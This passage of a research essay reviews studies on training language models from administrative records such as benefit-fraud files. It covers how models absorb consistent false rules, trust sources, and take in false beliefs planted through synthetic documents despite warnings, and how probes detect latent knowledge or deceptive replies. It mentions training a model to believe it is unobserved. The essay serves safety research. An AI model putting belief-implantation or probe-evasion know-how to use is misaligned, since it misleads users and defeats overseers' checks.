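The comparison favors the survey model because 22% of the people in the survey had a child, against 15% in the registers. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, with a margin of error that includes the register model's score. But when they tested both models on the same people, the register model made larger errors. The register model, with four million files, therefore did at best as well as the survey model, with about a thousand questionnaires.

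The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have children. A simple model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and most of the survey models the teams submitted did no better. Two of the strongest models scored substantially lower when the researchers removed this answer from their inputs.

More sophisticated methods did not make up for the missing answer. One team adapted life2vec to the Dutch registers, and another trained a language model on register entries rewritten as sentences. Both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional model made of decision trees. Adding more people to the training data barely helped after the first 100,000. The ceiling in the table comes from a simulation of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. The models scored below that ceiling, so these kinds of chance explain only part of the shortfall.

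Fraud also depends partly on intention, which a register doesn't record, so a larger model or a longer file might not help predict it.

### Errors that follow a rule

Developers might hope that a model trained on enough text will learn the truth because mistakes cancel out. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones that could have appeared. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

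The largest of the original models gave the correct solution 59% of the time when the mistakes were random, and 48.8% of the time when the wrong solutions all came from one false rule. The second figure was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, so the model showed no real preference either way. Models up to 35 times larger also gave the correct solution about 50% of the time against a consistent false rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, a small model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs.

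The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. It left the correct solution with 55.6%, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why. These models are also tiny compared with commercial ones, which can draw on much more knowledge to spot a contradiction.

Institutions make both random and consistent errors in their records. Training may partly filter out random ones, such as a clerk's occasional typing mistakes. But if an office enters "fraud" whenever someone fails to answer a letter, the error follows a consistent rule, and nothing obvious would lead the model to reject it. The office's files are also harder than the mathematics problems in one respect, because each problem came with both the correct answer and the wrong one, while the claimant's true situation may not appear in the file at all.

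### Learning which sources to trust

A model can learn to absorb more from one source than from another without being told to. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using 4,000 famous people whose names they replaced with random strings of letters. They trained a language model on questions and answers about these people, and on definitions of which string stood for whom.

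Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might equate a certain string with Socrates when the answers about that string described someone who had lived in Britain.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, some with the first tag and some with the second, but no questions or answers. The model later answered questions about a new string better if the string's definition had the first tag. The difference was small but persisted over 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was greater in larger models.

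In this experiment, a source is reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data. The researchers also tried tags that were right only most of the time. If the first tag was reliable enough, the model absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the second tag, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false ones.

A model could come to trust a benefit office in the same way even when the office is wrong. Suppose the training data include 100 cases in which the office wrongly recorded fraud. In each case, a debt notice and a housing file repeat the office's finding, and only the claimant denies it, in a letter. A model that rates sources by how often other documents agree with them would learn to trust the office over the claimants.

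When asked directly whose name a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, which did not occur when they trained the model on all the data at once. It is therefore unclear exactly what the model had learned about the reliable tag.

Other researchers have added real source labels to training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo, which puts each document's web address above it for the first 90% of training. The last 10% has no addresses, so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average score on ten tests as one trained on 50% more text without addresses.

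This was a gain in efficiency. The study did not test whether the model could tell truthful sites from untruthful ones. The closest of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with addresses, but the model trained on more text without them reached 37.8, so the addresses may have done little specifically for truthfulness. After experiments with scrambled addresses, Gao and colleagues concluded that the labels mainly help by showing which documents come from the same source.

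Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, added the country and continent as well as the web address to news articles. They wanted a model to change its answer when the correct answer depends on the place, as with the month in which the school year starts. They asked the same question for two countries and counted how often the model's preference shifted to the right answer for each. Every model in this comparison learned from the prompt which country the question was about, so the only difference was whether it had seen the labels during training:

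| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The improvement is modest, and this study does not test truthfulness either. Labels like these could still be quite useful for records, because the same word can mean different things in different offices. A model might learn that credit-scoring companies and the federal student loan programme define "default" differently. This would help it interpret an entry, but not determine whether the entry was correct.

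### Warnings on false documents

The simplest way to deal with a doubtful record would be to put a warning on it before training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how deeply a model can absorb a false claim. Their 24 claims ranged from the plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, to the absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, they trained a language model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

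The researchers count a model as believing a claim if it acts as though the claim were true, even on tasks that never mention it. For example, they trained a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write software for a smart oven. The models usually kept to the plausible claims, even when another model argued against those claims or the researchers told them in an instruction that their training had included something false.

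Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with different warnings:

| Added to the training text | Effect |
|---|---|
| A sentence on each document saying it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief | Weakened belief in absurd claims only |
| The same sentence, plus a list of the false parts | Weakened belief in absurd claims only |
| An instruction on each document to pretend that the false claim was true | Prevented belief in absurd claims, but not in all the others |
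| The same instruction at the start of invented chats, used in place of documents | Prevented belief in every category |

When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the warnings and identified the contents as false. Training on the documents still changed the models' later answers. The false claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, although all the models in the study are now more than a year old.

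The researchers suspect that an instruction to pretend makes the model learn the claim as part of a role, which it drops when the instruction is gone. That approach would be awkward for an archive of benefit files, because most of the entries are probably correct, and training the model to treat them all as make-believe would lose the correct ones too.

The models learned claims roughly equally well from documents that cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This seems to conflict with the experiment on tags, where the source mattered. The tags probably helped the model predict other text in its training data, the answers about each person. Nothing else in the training data of Slocum and colleagues depended on the warning, so taking it into account did not improve the model's predictions. If so, a label such as "unverified" would work better if the training data also showed how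 often unverified entries turn out to be wrong.

Training can also remove a model's existing caution. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that would accept any claim placed in a special section of its prompt. Safety researchers could use such a model to see how it behaves when it wrongly believes that nobody is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each claim in the special section before its document. They then tested the model on new claims and counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as the source.

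The original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with a false claim, but it nearly always said where the claim had come from. The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into words as it answered. When a claim was false, the translations for the original model included words such as "false" and "wrong", while those for the trained model were much like its translations for true claims.

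The original behaviour is much better for someone reading a case file, because the answer uses the claim but names its source. The training replaced this behaviour by showing the model thousands of documents that stated a claim from the prompt as plain fact. Official summaries often state the claims in an officer's report the same way. There is no evidence yet that training on ordinary case files has this effect, but a developer could easily test for it by counting how often the model names a claim's source before and after training.

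The training worked less well for claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the model more often attributed those claims to the prompt. This is encouraging because the model also has no earlier knowledge of a stranger's benefit claim.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

A model that repeats a false record may still contain information showing that the record is wrong. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", or finding patterns inside a model that track the truth even when its answers do not. But people can check a method only on questions they can answer themselves, and it may fail on the others.

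Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a test in which the right answers were known. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so 21 + 34 = 65 was labelled true.

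The researchers then trained probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's internal numbers into a score for whether a statement is true. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. This tested whether a probe had found the model's knowledge of the correct answer or had learned to predict the model's next answer, in which case it would repeat Bob's mistakes.

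The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75%. The probes worked best on the middle layers of the models. In later layers, they sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. A related method, which looked for unusual internal activity, usually distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's without having been trained on any of Bob's.

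More recent studies have extended this work to other kinds of untruthful answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trains truthfulness probes on Chinese models. To check its method, the paper first repeats an earlier experiment with a deception probe. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary replies, the probe caught 87% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

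Slocum and colleagues' results are less encouraging for records. When they applied standard truth probes to models trained on false documents, the probes generally rated the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except when the false claim was among the most absurd. They also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed three of the five plausible claims about events within the model's general knowledge and every claim about later events. If a model learns from false records, a probe may also rate their claims as true.

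A more basic problem with administrative records is that a probe can't recover knowledge the model never had. The models that Mallen and colleagues used either already knew the right answers or learned them from the prompts with Alice. But there may be nobody who knows whether a particular claimant committed fraud, and in that case the model couldn't have learned the answer from any document.

Probes could still help when the file contains clues. Suppose the post office returned the benefit office's letter undelivered, and a scan of the envelope is in the file. A model might represent internally that the claimant never saw the letter, but still repeat the office's finding of fraud because its training rewarded that answer. A probe might detect that mismatch. To check the probe, a developer would need some files for which someone had established the truth separately.

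### Why some cases need an independent check

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could be learning to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model will give. Alice always answers correctly, so both fit her data equally well. Only prompts where the two differ, such as Bob's, can distinguish them.

The same ambiguity affects a model trained on benefit files. Suppose an office has 1,000 files. In 100 of them the claimant admitted hiding a job, and in 800 the claimant sent bank statements and payslips that showed no hidden job. The other 100 claimants never replied. The office entered "fraud" for everyone who admitted hiding a job and everyone who didn't reply. Unknown to the office, 30 of the people who didn't reply were hiding a job, which their employers' payroll records would show.

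One model predicts the office's code, and another predicts whether the person had a hidden job. For simplicity, suppose that each is perfect at its own task. The table shows how many files each model gets right:

| Files and how the developer marks them | Model that predicts the code | Model that predicts hidden jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 900 people who replied, by code or payroll | 900 | 900 |
| 100 people who did not reply, by the code | 100 | 30 |
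| 100 people who did not reply, by payroll | 30 | 100 |

If the developer leaves out the people who did not reply, the models tie. If she includes them and uses the code as the correct answer, she will choose the wrong model. Ten times as many files of the same kinds would not change either result.

Payroll checks on a few of the 100 people would quickly separate the models. If the developer picks five at random, there is only about a 0.2% chance that all five had a hidden job, which would leave the models tied. Measuring how often the code is wrong takes more work. To estimate the share of people with hidden jobs to within five percentage points, an office with many thousands of unanswered letters would need to check about 320 of them.

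The developer can also train the model on the results of these checks. Suppose she checks 20 of the 100 people and finds that six had hidden jobs. She can train on those 20 with the payroll result as the label, count each person five times, and leave out the codes for the other 80. The model will then learn that someone who did not reply has about a 30% chance of having hidden a job, instead of treating it as certain. Another sample of 20 might easily have included four or eight people with hidden jobs, but either result would be far closer to the truth than the office's codes.

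The developer should draw the cases at random rather than on suspicion, as in random tax audits. The evidence also has to be independent of the original decision. A second letter to the same address would mostly go unanswered like the first, and the office still would not know why.

A language model needs fewer checked cases if its only task is to describe the record accurately. The statement "the office entered a fraud code after she did not reply" is correct whether or not the woman had a hidden job, and a developer can verify it from the file alone. The developer could therefore easily produce thousands of such training examples. The developer could also rewrite the records themselves, changing "she committed fraud" to "the office entered the code 'fraud'". Slocum and colleagues tested warnings that left the false claims unchanged, so their results don't show whether rewriting the claims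 would work.

The model needs checked cases to estimate how likely the code is to be right, and some facts are very hard to check. Payroll records would not show a job that paid in cash, or whether the claimant knew that she had to report her wages. An investigator might find out by interviewing her, but if she has moved away or died, the best answer the model could learn to give is that the file is not enough to answer the question.
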